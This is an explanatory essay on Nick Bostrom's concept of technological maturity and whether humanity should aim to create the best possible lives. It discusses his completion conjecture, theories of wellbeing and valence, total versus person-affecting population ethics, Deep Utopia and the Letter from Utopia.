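# Technological Maturity and the Best Possible Lives: Bostrom's Idea and Its Bearing on Long-Run Aims

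## What the question is and the terms it needs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "technological maturity" to mean having close to the highest economic productivity and control over nature that a civilisation could feasibly achieve. Humanity is a long way from it. Bostrom thinks that a civilisation that reached it could give its members far better lives than any human has had so far, and that no law of physics prevents this. If he is right, should humanity's long-run aim be to produce as many such lives as possible?

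It is easier to say yes to small improvements than to large ones. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom observed that everyone can see the appeal of the present world without childhood leukaemia, but that if one keeps adding such improvements, the result eventually stops looking attractive, even to the person who chose them. That reaction may be a failure of imagination, or some of the things people value may be lost along the way.

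Bostrom, who was born in Sweden and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, has worked on parts of this question for more than twenty years. Five of his texts matter most:

- 2002: *Existential Risks* (2002), an article in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, with a first version from 2001.
- 2003: *Astronomical Waste*, an article.
- 2008: *Letter from Utopia* (2008), a short literary piece in the form of a letter from a possible future person. Bostrom wrote the first version around 2006 and revised the text as late as 2020.
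- 2013: *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), an article in *Global Policy*.
- 2024: *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book.

In 2002 Bostrom described what humanity stood to lose as "posthumanity", a society of beings with minds, bodies and lifespans greatly enhanced by technology. By 2013 he was using "technological maturity" instead. The newer term covers only what a civilisation can do and leaves open what sort of beings its members are.

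### Four claims

Getting from "far better lives are possible" to "we should produce as much very good experience as we can" takes more than one step. Laid out in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Mature technology would give a civilisation close to the greatest control over nature that is feasible.
2. With that control it could make lives far better than any present life.
3. Reaching technological maturity safely therefore deserves high priority.
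4. Once there, the civilisation should put its resources into very good experiences.

Bostrom argues for claims 1 to 3. Claim 4 needs further premises, and someone can accept everything before it and still turn it down.

The claim about control over nature is close to true by the definition of "maturity", though how much that control would include is an open question. The claim about better lives has more content, because it combines a guess about what minds could be like with a judgement about what counts as better. The narrator of the Letter offers an assurance about the guess ("My existence breaks no law of nature"), and in 2013 Bostrom wrote more soberly that mature capabilities could plausibly yield "astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives".

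Bostrom's priority is to reach maturity safely. He wants humanity to raise its chances of arriving there without going extinct, getting stuck, or spoiling most of the value on the way, and he doubts that the shortest path is the best one. Part of his reasoning is that our understanding of what is valuable may be confused, so we have reason to preserve and improve our ability to recognise value and act on it later. Similarly, a teenager can have good reason to finish school without knowing what she will do afterwards, and not knowing may even strengthen that reason.

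That is a case for reaching maturity with the choices still open, but it doesn't settle how to spend the resources. Bostrom's list of ways a technologically mature future could go badly wrong includes one with "vast numbers of very happy minds" that still lacks "some other crucial ingredient". If such a failure is even possible, very good feelings on a vast scale are not guaranteed to be enough. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he said that raw pleasure "might ultimately be the most important single thing", but he immediately added richer experiences, such as taking pleasure in beauty or in understanding something, and then activities with goals that people set for themselves, as golfers do.

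In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) likewise argues that a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall radically short of the best that is feasible. But he thinks it would be a great mistake to commit today to any particular vision of the ideal, and a decision to fill the future with pleasant experience would be such a commitment.

To reach claim 4, one would roughly have to believe that only experiences ultimately matter (or that they matter so much that the rest hardly counts), that an experience is good because of how it feels, and that creating new beings to have such experiences is a gain. Philosophers dispute all three views and have terms for discussing them.

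### Final value and instrumental value

A thing has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it leads to. A trip to the dentist has only instrumental value, because nobody would go if it did nothing for their teeth. Healthy teeth are useful in turn for avoiding toothache and enjoying dinner, and the chain of reasons eventually ends in something a person wants for its own sake.

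Wealth is the usual example of a merely instrumental good, including in the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). Technological maturity is also merely instrumental. It is a set of capabilities, and a civilisation could have all of them and do nothing worthwhile with them. Anyone who wants humanity to reach technological maturity should therefore explain, at least roughly, what it would be good for.

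It can be hard to tell whether a thing has final value. Bostrom asks readers to imagine an event that reduces biodiversity but has no other significant effect, so that no human or other creature that matters morally is worse off. People who think something has still been lost are treating biodiversity as valuable for its own sake, and so reject the idea that only experiences matter.

Many philosophers use "intrinsic" where this report uses "final". Zimmerman and Bradley (2025), in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, describe intrinsic value both as the value a thing has "in itself" and as its value "for its own sake". Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, separate the two. On their usage, a thing's intrinsic value depends on its internal properties, while its final value is its value as an end. A grandmother's wedding ring might have final value that isn't intrinsic,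 since her family may treasure it for its own sake but because of who wore it, which is not an internal property of the ring. The distinction matters here because some of the goods that people fear losing in a utopia, such as a real friendship rather than a convincing imitation, seem to depend on facts outside anyone's head.

### Valence

The valence of an experience is how good or bad it feels to the one who has it. A toothache has negative valence, and eating a cookie usually has positive valence (both examples are from Barlassina's *Valence*). Looking at a pen on a desk presumably has neither. Read strictly, a "very good experience" is one with very high positive valence, whatever its other features.

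That target makes sense only if the pleasantness of a meal and the pleasantness of solving a problem are the same sort of thing, so that one can be greater than the other. This isn't obvious from introspection. Barlassina reports three considerations in its favour from earlier work by the philosopher Peter Carruthers. A single brain network seems to underlie valence across very different stimuli, including sex and money. Paracetamol alters the unpleasantness of both social and physical pain. People also choose between unlike pleasures, which would be easy to explain if they were comparing amounts of one thing.

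Carruthers (2023) writes in *On Valence* that the brain handles positive and negative valence in largely distinct networks, and he infers that the two do not lie on a single line with a neutral point in the middle. He still thinks that people can compare them directly and trade one off against the other. But a single scale with a zero point is too simple a picture of feeling, and anyone who hopes to add up the good and bad in a whole civilisation should probably worry a little about that.

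Barlassina and Carruthers disagree about what valence is. For Barlassina, a pleasant experience carries a command to have more of that same experience, and an unpleasant one carries the opposite command. Carruthers takes valence to be a representation of value, a signal that something is good or bad for the creature, and he allows that such signals can occur unconsciously. Only felt valence bears on the question of very good experiences, because a signal that nobody feels is not an experience. But a civilisation that set out to build minds with extraordinarily pleasant experiences would want to know which theory is right so that it knew what to build.

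### Three theories of wellbeing

Wellbeing is what is ultimately good *for* someone, so it is narrower than value in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted theories of wellbeing into three families. These are easiest to tell apart when applied to a single case, such as a woman who plays the viola in an amateur quartet every Thursday evening.

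Hedonists hold that how well a life goes depends only on how pleasant or unpleasant its experiences are. On this view, the quartet is good for her to the extent that her enjoyment of it outweighs the tedium of practising, and the friendship and the music matter only through the feelings they cause.

Preference-satisfaction theorists (also called desire theorists) hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Suppose a woman wants to play Haydn decently with three other musicians and wants them to value her playing. She believes they do, but they have been looking for someone to replace her. On this view, her life is worse because her desire to be valued is unmet, even if she never finds out and enjoys every rehearsal.

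On an objective-list view, goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement make a life go better in themselves. The quartet gives her two of those, even in a week when she is too tired to enjoy the evening. Critics find this view high-handed because it implies that something can be good for people who neither like it nor want it. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which these goods benefit a person only if she enjoys or wants them.

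For most lives, these theories have similar practical implications, because people tend to want friends and to enjoy having them. Mature technology could separate the enjoyment from the friends. It might give her the feeling of a Thursday evening with her quartet when there is no quartet, no friends and no viola, and a hedonist would have to count that as just as good for her.

Hedonism fits claim 4 most naturally, but it isn't the only theory compatible with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates the question of which things make a life go well from the question of why they do. A hedonist and a desire theorist could agree that pleasant experiences are the only good thing in someone's life, the hedonist because they are pleasant and the desire theorist because they are what that person wants. A desire theorist could therefore accept claim 4 for a population that wanted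 nothing except pleasure, but not once somebody wanted something else.

Hedonism about wellbeing is a view about what is good for people. It leaves open whether other things, such as biodiversity or justice, also have value and a claim on the same resources. To rule that out, a hedonist also needs to assume what philosophers call welfarism, the view that wellbeing is the only value.

### The total view and the person-affecting view

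A theory of wellbeing is about how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Whether an extra life makes the world better is a separate question, so such a theory does not settle whether a civilisation should create more beings in order to make them happy.

Imagine a couple deciding whether to have a second child. The child would be happy, and (to keep things simple) nobody else would be better or worse off. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so having the child makes the world better. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, write this as the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing:

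value = *N* × *Q*

On the total view, a world of 100 people at level 10 is exactly as good as a world of 200 people at level 5, since both total 1,000. The view also implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are superb, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. It recommends the *best possible* lives only where they produce the largest sum.

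On the person-affecting view, what matters is how outcomes affect people who exist or will exist anyway, so the couple do not improve the world merely by adding a happy child to it. Jan Narveson defended this position in 1967 and still holds its central idea. He argued that you cannot benefit someone by giving them life, because before the child exists there is no one to receive the benefit. In reply, Parfit contrasted an impersonal principle ("We ought to increase happiness") with a person-affecting one ("It is better to do what affects people for the better"). The two principles are hard to tell apart when the set of people is fixed, but they differ when a choice changes who will exist.

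The person-affecting view fits many people's feelings about having children, but it has awkward results of its own. Most of its defenders want to say that creating a miserable life is bad, and Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill point out that this is hard to justify while denying that creating a happy life is good. They also describe a choice between two future populations made up of different people, one with wonderful lives and the other with much worse lives that are still worth living. In its simplest form, a view that gives no weight to creating good lives ranks the two as equal, which few people can believe. More complicated versions avoid this result, as do several intermediate positions, such as counting a new life as a gain only if its wellbeing is above some threshold.

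Almost none of the people who might live in a technologically mature civilisation exist yet, and many never will unless somebody decides to create them. Their absence would be an enormous loss on the total view but no loss on a strict person-affecting view. On the person-affecting view, the case for reaching maturity would have to rest on what it could do for people who will exist anyway.

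## What technological maturity means

The case for reaching technological maturity depends on what a mature civilisation could do. In his 2013 article, Bostrom defined maturity as having capabilities that bring productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". Later in the article, he adds that he means feasible "in the fullness of time and in the absence of catastrophic defeaters".

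### The definition, phrase by phrase

Bostrom gives examples of the *capabilities* he has in mind. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space on a large scale with von Neumann probes, machines that fly to another star and build copies of themselves from whatever they find there. It could also redesign human biology and build extremely powerful computers. On these it could run whole-brain emulations (software copies of particular human brains) and new kinds of sentient and superintelligent mind with no human original. He adds that there may be many more capabilities, some of which people today can't fully imagine.

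A civilisation doesn't have to do any of this to count as mature. Bostrom explains in a footnote that the technologies only have to be available to it, meaning that it could "easily and quickly" develop and deploy them if it decided to.

*Economic productivity* is roughly how much a civilisation can produce with the resources it has. *Control over nature* is broader and includes things that economists wouldn't usually count as output, such as deflecting an asteroid or stopping the body from ageing. Bostrom gives no unit for either and no rule for combining them.

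The words *close to* allow a civilisation to count as mature before it has developed every possible technology. Bostrom suggests that a mature civilisation would be fairly safe, partly because "fewer potentially dangerous technologies" would be left to discover, which implies that some could remain. Without the words *close to*, even a minor improvement, such as a slightly better glue, would show that a civilisation had not been mature.

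*Feasibly* is the hardest word to interpret. The phrases about the fullness of time and catastrophic defeaters set the standard at what humanity could reach if it had as long as it needed and no disaster stopped it. The standard would be much lower if it depended on a civilisation's current circumstances. A civilisation might collapse and permanently lose a resource it needed to recover, which is one of the ways Bostrom thinks a collapse could become permanent. Wooden ploughs might then be the best it could ever manage, and a few villages of subsistence farmers would count as technologically mature.

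### The completion conjecture

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), gives a reason to expect a civilisation to get near the maximum. According to the conjecture, as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

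Bostrom pictures the possible capabilities as a large box and research effort as sand poured into it. The corners where people pour first fill up first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. On this view, a government that funds fusion rather than batteries changes the order in which technologies arrive, but not what humanity can do in the end.

The conjecture is easier to believe because it covers only important basic capabilities. The EA Forum wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture* gives a looser version that covers *all* the capabilities physics allows, including ones that people may never bother to develop, such as a steam-powered violin.

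Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. Even if the conjecture is true, humanity could fail to reach technological maturity because research stops.

If people can take each step toward a technology, having many difficult steps only delays it. Bostrom suggests that a technology could be out of reach if it were so complicated and so intolerant of errors that engineers could neither develop it by trial and error nor assemble it from separately tested parts. He thinks such barriers are unlikely to block every route to a radically different human condition, because they would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence all at once.

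That is a good reply to someone who thinks technology will level off soon. It gives less support to the conjecture, which covers *every* important basic capability and would be false if a single one stayed out of reach. Maturity is less demanding, since a civilisation can be close to the maximum with a few gaps. The conjecture, if true, would therefore be more than enough to make maturity likely in a civilisation that survives and keeps developing technology. But the evidence for such a sweeping claim is thin. Technology has tended to accumulate over human history, with exceptions, and that is the record of one species over a short time.

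### From "posthuman" to "mature"

Bostrom needed a notion like this before he settled on the name. His simulation argument of 2003 turned on a "posthuman" stage, at which a civilisation has most of the capabilities that people can already show to be consistent with physical law and with limits on materials and energy. The restatement by Bostrom (2016), in *Are you in a computer simulation?*, is about technological maturity instead. It assumes that conscious experience depends on a pattern of computation and not on biological matter, so that a computer could have it. A mature civilisation could then run astronomical numbers of simulations of its ancestors with a small fraction of its resources, and at least one of three things must be true:

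- Species at the human level almost always die out before they reach maturity.
- Mature civilisations have almost no interest in running such simulations.
- We are almost certainly living in one.

The possibility that mature civilisations have no interest only makes sense because a civilisation can have an ability and leave it alone.

In *The Future of Humanity*, "posthuman" has a much weaker meaning. Bostrom counts a condition as posthuman if it has at least one of these features: more than a trillion people, a life expectancy above 500 years, a large share of people whose cognitive abilities are well beyond the current human maximum, near-complete control over what most people see and hear, psychological suffering becoming rare, or some change just as deep. He estimates that people would live about a thousand years on average if their yearly risk of dying stayed at its age-20 level. A society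 that halted ageing would therefore be posthuman in this sense, even if nearly all of its technological development still lay ahead.

### Superintelligence, post-scarcity, energy use and utopia

Technological maturity and superintelligent AI are different things, though people sometimes use "technologically mature" to mean "has superintelligent AI". The two would probably arrive close together, because superintelligent machines could do the remaining research quickly. Bostrom says that a civilisation of such machines would count as mature as soon as it was powerful enough to do that. But he told Clearer Thinking that humanity could in principle get most of the same abilities, perhaps almost all, without advanced AI. Given unlimited time, people could write a separate program for each intellectual task in the economy. He thinks AI is the realistic route because it is far easier to build one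 system that can learn all the tasks. If superintelligent minds are feasible at all, a mature civilisation could presumably build them, but it might choose not to.

A society is post-scarcity when it can easily supply everyone with the goods they ordinarily want. That may require much less than mature technology. Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockayne, where there was always plenty to eat and nobody had to work. Bostrom observed in the interview that a full fridge no longer seems like a fantasy to most people.

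Scarcity could also persist at technological maturity. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom points out that an emulated person could be copied as quickly as a large piece of software, in minutes or hours, until the hardware ran out. If emulated people multiplied this way, each one's share of output might shrink to almost nothing, even in the most productive economy possible.

The Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. A Type II civilisation uses as much as its star gives off, and a Type III civilisation uses as much as a whole galaxy gives off. Technological maturity depends on what a civilisation can do with its energy. A civilisation that surrounded its star with crude solar panels and wasted most of the power would rank high on Kardashev's scale but still be far from maturity. A mature civilisation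 might still hold only its home planet, and Bostrom expects mature civilisations to normally start out this way.

Technological maturity is also distinct from utopia. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* describes most earlier utopias as "shallow". They still have scarcity, sickness and death, but the government shares things out fairly and everyone gets good, free health care. None of that requires anything close to maximum control over nature. A mature civilisation could also be a bad place to live. Bostrom imagines a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities go unused. For similar reasons, he prefers the phrase "technological development" to "progress", which suggests that things are getting better.

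### Four test cases

A civilisation might ban most of what it could do, allowing no emulated minds, redesigned bodies or probes. Whether it is mature depends on whether the ban stopped only the use of these technologies or also the research, and a visitor might not be able to tell which. If people understand the technologies and the law only forbids their use, the civilisation could deploy them soon after a repeal, so it is mature. If the ban stopped the research, and catching up would take another thousand years, it is not. A research ban that lasted for ever would result in permanent stagnation, and one of Bostrom's examples of stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change.

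The footnote's meaning depends heavily on the word "quickly", which Bostrom doesn't quantify. Elsewhere in the same article he calls a delay of several million years "brief", because he is comparing it with the future of the universe. If "quickly" could mean that long, present-day humanity might already count as mature, which is absurd. In the footnote he must mean a human timescale, probably years or decades.

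The definition also requires that the civilisation could deploy the technologies if it *decided* to. Bostrom mentions that a regime might use constant surveillance and drugs that act on the brain to make its overthrow impossible. A regime with mature technology could do that and still meet the definition, even though its subjects could never choose to use the capabilities they had in theory.

*A civilisation that has just built a superintelligence and holds one planet.* If maturity meant a total output close to the maximum, this civilisation would fail badly, since a galaxy's worth of matter and energy would let it produce vastly more. But Bostrom separates technology from resources, in the way that economists do:

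output = *F*(resources)

Maturity concerns *F*, the production function, which describes how well a civilisation turns what it has into what it wants. Bostrom writes that a newly mature civilisation would have only "a modest endowment of physical resources", meaning one planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system. He adds that expansion would take a very long time because nothing travels faster than light.

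A civilisation can therefore be technologically mature while confined to one planet, but it might not be mature if it has only recently developed superintelligence. Even a superintelligence may need to run experiments and build factories, and if that takes fifty years, the civilisation is not mature on the first day. Some capabilities could also require more equipment than fits on one planet, such as a scientific instrument the size of a solar system. A civilisation couldn't develop those quickly however clever it was, but it could probably lack a few of them and still meet the definition, which only requires capabilities "close to" the maximum.

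*A civilisation with great power over matter and poor coordination* is the most awkward of the four. In 2013 Bostrom treated technology, coordination and insight as separate dimensions, and he described futures in which humanity reaches maturity and then splits into competing factions. Such a civilisation would therefore be technologically mature even if its factions couldn't cooperate.

In *The Future of Humanity*, however, Bostrom uses "technology" broadly enough to include institutions. His examples include double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order, a manual for running meetings. On that usage, the best feasible way of keeping the peace is also a technology, and the quarrelling civilisation lacks it. The footnote about availability doesn't settle the matter, because the factions may know which institutions would work and could set them up quickly if they all agreed to, but they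 can't agree.

The narrower usage is more helpful because it lets one describe the danger of a civilisation whose power has grown faster than its ability to cooperate. It requires reading "economic productivity" as what an economy *could* produce. The factions can waste a great deal on weapons even if war never breaks out, as Bostrom notes, so what they actually produce for anyone's benefit might be far below the maximum.

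Suppose one route of development leads to extraordinary living machinery and another to extraordinary electronics, and each uses up the entire supply of an element the other needs. A civilisation that completes one route can never take the other.

Bostrom doesn't discuss a case like this in either article, and the completion conjecture implies that it won't arise, since the order in which people develop technologies isn't supposed to affect which ones they end up with. If the two peaks are about equally high, it seems fair to call a civilisation on either of them mature, even though it can't do everything that was once feasible. If its peak is much lower than the other, the civilisation has made a mistake that it can't undo. It is doing as well as it now can, but it falls well short of what was feasible at the outset, so it never reaches maturity. It would stagnate permanently at a very high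 level, and its members might not realise that they could have done better.

### Is there a single maximum, and could anyone tell?

The peak technological levels of two civilisations can't always be ranked without deciding how much each capability matters. If one civilisation can do everything another can and more, it is ahead. But if one is better at computing and the other at growing forests, the ranking depends on how much weight each ability is given. Bostrom's definition refers to "the maximum" as if there were only one.

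Bostrom has part of an answer. He writes that with mature technology, most factors of production are interchangeable and reduce to basic physical resources. A civilisation that can turn almost anything into almost anything else could easily switch from computing to forests, so differences in specialisation would matter much less. This makes a single broad peak of capability more plausible but doesn't prove that there is one. It is probably safest to read maturity as a region, which a civilisation has reached when no feasible advance would add much to what it can do, on any reasonable view of what is worth doing.

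The engineer Eric Drexler coined the term "theoretical applied science" for the use of computer simulation and established physics to study systems that nobody can build yet. Bostrom thinks this is arguably the best method available for judging whether an imagined technology is feasible, though he admits that it won't always give a definite answer. Researchers can use it to show that particular technologies are possible, but not that they have identified every possible one, so a civilisation couldn't use it to confirm that it had reached technological maturity.

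Physics also sets some limits. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which falls with temperature, so engineers whose computers came within a few per cent of that minimum would know there was little left to gain on that measure. We know of no such limit for undiscovered physics or for clever ideas in general. A thousand years without an important discovery might mean that a civilisation was mature, or that it was stuck. Wrongly believing it was mature would be a serious mistake, because it might stop looking for further discoveries.

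### Plasticity and autopotency

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* is about what life would be like if the transition to technological maturity went well. On an earlier version of the book's official page, he wrote that at technological maturity "human nature becomes entirely malleable". He calls this plasticity, a condition in which people can reshape both the world and themselves at will. He distinguishes it from the post-instrumental condition, in which nobody needs to make an effort for practical purposes.

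The two are connected, as some of the book's examples show. In a 2024 review of Bostrom's book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton explains its distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Redundancy is shallow when machines do all the jobs, but a person still has to exercise to stay fit and study to learn Portuguese. It is deep when those efforts are pointless too, because tiny robots condition her muscles while she sleeps and an AI edits the language into her brain. (Bostrom devotes a five-page handout to whether such editing could work.) Machines that can do every job are enough for shallow redundancy, but deep redundancy also requires detailed control over bodies and brains. Daniel S. Smith, reviewing the book for the *Times of Israel* blogs, illustrates the difference with Bill Gates, who doesn't have to work but still has to brush his teeth.

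Bostrom calls control over oneself "autopotency", which ToSummarise.com's *New Book Summary* defines as the ability to modify ourselves and our internal states. Someone with this power could stop being afraid of flying, or find a dull afternoon fascinating, by changing only their own mind. Some people's minds already differ from the norm in ways this basic. One of Bostrom's examples is congenital analgesia, a condition in which people feel no pain. He had suggested earlier, in *The Future of Humanity*, that drugs and other technologies might let people adjust their personality, mental energy and romantic attachments.

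The 2013 definition already covers autopotency. Brains are part of nature, so a civilisation with close to the maximum feasible control over nature has close to the maximum feasible control over brains. Nobody can yet say with confidence how much control is feasible, because researchers still disagree about what makes an experience pleasant.

Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* complains that the book never explores how beings other than humans would fare at maturity. The reviewer calls it a fantasy that *Homo sapiens* would rule a solved universe with its biology and its desires from the savanna intact. The criticism seems right, since if human nature is entirely malleable, it would be surprising if everyone left it unchanged. But it doesn't apply to Bostrom's 2013 definition, where "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever form it takes.

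### The limits that remain

A mature civilisation's capabilities are close to the maximum, but they still have limits. It can't send a message faster than light, and its supply of free energy (energy that can do useful work) strictly limits what it can make. *New Book Summary* mentions other limits in the book that come from the nature of human values. These are stranger, because better technology doesn't loosen them.

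Some goods depend on rank. Bostrom's example in the Clearer Thinking interview is two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to add twenty metres, and so on. No amount of growth can satisfy them both. This is why Bostrom doesn't define a solved world as one in which everybody's preferences are satisfied. Autopotency would let the loser remove his wish for the biggest yacht and be content without it.

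Values can also conflict. Bostrom suggested in the same interview that if everyone's conduct were on record, there might be no crime, and a swindler couldn't cheat one person and move on to the next. He also saw obvious ways such a world could become a nightmare, and said he didn't really know which arrangement would be best. Technology might soften the conflict, for instance with a machine that watches everyone but keeps records only of crimes. It still can't detect every crime while leaving people entirely unobserved.

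Shortform's *PDF Summary* also lists the balance between attack and defence among the technological unknowns. If destroying things remains much easier than protecting them even with the best feasible technology, technologically mature neighbours will have to accept this or find a political way round it.

Autopotency has a limit. People with this power could abolish boredom but not "boringness", the writer Calum Chace says in his review. He cites Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired his brain to exult in carving perfect table legs. After more than 160,000 of them Peer still isn't bored, but his life is profoundly boring. A hedonist might answer that this is no limit, since Peer's experience lacks nothing he could miss.

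## The Letter from Utopia and whether such a life would be good for us

Peer's example does little to recommend redesigning one's own mind. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" makes a much better case for it. The letter begins "Dear Human" and ends "Your Possible Future Self", and its narrator has a life so good that our best moments barely hint at it.

The narrator writes on behalf of a population. Some are people alive today as they might become, some are the possible futures of children not yet born, and some are artificial persons whom somebody might create. None of them exists yet, and the narrator wants the reader to help bring them into existence.

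### What the narrator asks for

The narrator starts by asking the reader to remember a moment of bliss, such as being in love, a long conversation on a terrace at night, or a prayer that seemed to reach someone. In the best of these moments, people wonder why life can't always be like this. Within an hour the feeling wears off and they return to commuter trains and spreadsheets, even slightly relieved, because "we are not built for lasting bliss". The narrator says the moment was only a hint, like the word "sun" written in yellow ink compared with the real sun.

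To reach Utopia, people would have to make three transformations. They need technology that changes their physical situation, and the narrator doesn't think that meditation or an act of parliament will be enough.

The narrator says humans must secure life, because their bodies wear out after about seventy years, which is too short even for a proper start. They must attack every cause of early death, above all ageing, and eventually move their minds to something more durable than flesh. The narrator considers any death before the universe runs down premature if the person's life is good.

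They must also expand cognition. The narrator tells readers to thank their ears for music, not the lyre. A creature without hearing would miss all music and never know it, and humans may be missing other things because they lack the right faculty. Finally, they must elevate wellbeing. Getting rid of misery is urgent, but there is also an "upside imperative" to make possible enjoyments that no human has had yet.

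The Letter praises the mind as well as pleasure, though readers may mainly remember the pleasure, which the inhabitants of Utopia sprinkle in their tea. The narrator claims to have read all our libraries and experienced many kinds of human life, and to have ideas that nobody could form without such wide experience. The mind is both a means of reaching Utopia and part of what makes it worth reaching. A life of pleasure alone could lack most of what the narrator is proudest of.

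The narrator is also nervous that the pursuit of Utopia will bring out the worst in people. Every emotion has a function, the narrator warns, so people who weed out suffering carelessly could damage the minds they are trying to improve. The narrator tells them to "go easy on your paradise-engineering" until they are wise enough to do it well, offers no blueprint, and denies that Utopia is a place or a form of society. These passages conflict with reading the Letter as a licence to force others into bliss, but they fit a little awkwardly with the remark that guilt, in Utopia, is knowing that people could have created it sooner.

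### The argument inside the Letter

Without the imagery, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A few human moments are far better than ordinary life, and they show a direction in which life could improve.
2. The goods people can reach depend on their capacities, so there may be great goods that no human can reach.
3. Technology could extend those capacities, and no law of nature forbids it.
4. Lives much further in the same direction would be much better, and they would be better *for us*.

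The memory of a wonderful evening is decent evidence that life can be much better than it usually is, but weaker evidence that it could stay that good or become better still. A woman who has sprinted a hundred metres knows that she can go faster than a walk, but not that she could sprint for a week or double her speed. How intense experiences could become, and how long they could last, depends on how brains produce them.

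Andy Miah (2007), in *Letter to Utopia, v1.0*, doubts that our best moments are the right guide to a good life. Miah, a professor of science communication, wrote it as a reply to an early draft of the Letter, addressed to "Dear Posthumanity" from "Your Previous Self". He later published the reply as *Letter to Utopia* (2008), in the same journal issue as Bostrom's piece. He says he can't think of his life in terms of a best experience, and has gained insight from moments of extreme banality and even from suffering. The narrator's ecstatic love sounds to him like young love, whereas his own love for a long-term partner has grown through hardship they endured together.

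One could extrapolate from a long marriage as easily as from a night of passion. This suggests that life may be able to improve in several directions, not all of which lead to the narrator's Utopia, though it doesn't show that life can't improve.

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) gives a more explicit argument about what humans may be missing, one he had also used in an earlier essay, *Transhumanist Values*. Someone with much greater capacities than ours would have more thoughts to think, more emotions to feel and more things to do with a longer life. The set of ways of living open to them would therefore be enormously larger than the set open to someone with human capacities. Bostrom asks why we should suppose that the human set already contains all the best ways to live.

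Bostrom compares us to a tribe that has always lived in one deep valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon, and comes down to suggest that there are probably valuable things beyond the valley.

There are probably swamps out there as well. Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched, but he only needs some to be very good, since people could aim for those. And if someone with greater capacities could still live any life that a human can, then

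best life in *P* ≥ best life in *H*

because adding options to a set can't lower its maximum. This is a safe conclusion but a modest one, since the two could be equal. The "if" might also be false. Some human goods seem to depend on human limits, as when a walker values reaching a summit on foot because she can't fly there.

*Transhumanist Values* has a further argument for treating these unknown goods as *ours*, based on a dispositional theory of value that Bostrom borrows from the philosopher David Lewis. In his 2008 version, something is valuable for a person if and only if she would value it if she were perfectly rational, perfectly well informed and perfectly acquainted with it. A man who has never heard a string quartet may already have a reason to hear one if he would love it once he knew it. Similarly, ways of living that are closed to present humans could already be valuable for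 them.

The "perfectly acquainted" condition is hard to apply to a posthuman life. A person can get to know string quartets without changing much, but might have to become posthuman to get to know a posthuman life, and it isn't obvious that the resulting judge would still speak for the original person. Bostrom relies on the theory cautiously. He says that even unanimous approval from the people best placed to judge wouldn't prove that something is valuable, and that new information could overturn his own case.

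### One capacity at a time

The 2008 paper makes the same case in a calmer style, which may suit readers who find the Letter overheated. Bostrom calls a being posthuman if its healthspan, cognition or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. (He used the word differently in 2002, 2003 and 2009.) Someone still healthy and active at 170 would qualify, even if she were ordinary in every other way. He sets aside whether posthumans are feasible, what they would cost and how society would cope. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for most people alive today to *become* posthuman in some way.

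Bostrom's example begins with small changes. A person's bad knee heals, she follows difficult arguments more easily, and she hears structure in music that she used to miss. Instead of watching four hours of television a day, she plays in a jazz band and works on her first novel. So far she is within the normal human range. By her 170th birthday she is listening to music "that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak" and playing a game that mixes dance, humour and faculties that humans don't have. Few people would object to healing the knee, so those who object to the later changes need to explain where the changes stopped being improvements.

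Of the three capacities Bostrom discusses, his evidence is best for healthspan. In one survey, only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older. Later in the survey, 64 per cent said that living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and avoiding smoking, alcohol and stress. It is odd that more people favoured a long life when it came with these demands. Bostrom suggests that the first question may prompt people to show that they have come to terms with death, while the second feels more like a real choice.

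He puts more trust in people who are already old. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent wouldn't give up any of their remaining life in exchange for excellent health, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. Relatives and others who answered on the patients' behalf thought the patients would give up more. Similarly, many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with paraplegia, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living.

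These findings are a good reason to doubt a healthy thirty-year-old who says that 85 years will be plenty. They don't show that anyone would want to live a thousand years, because someone who wants one more year at every age up to 98 might still have had enough by 400.

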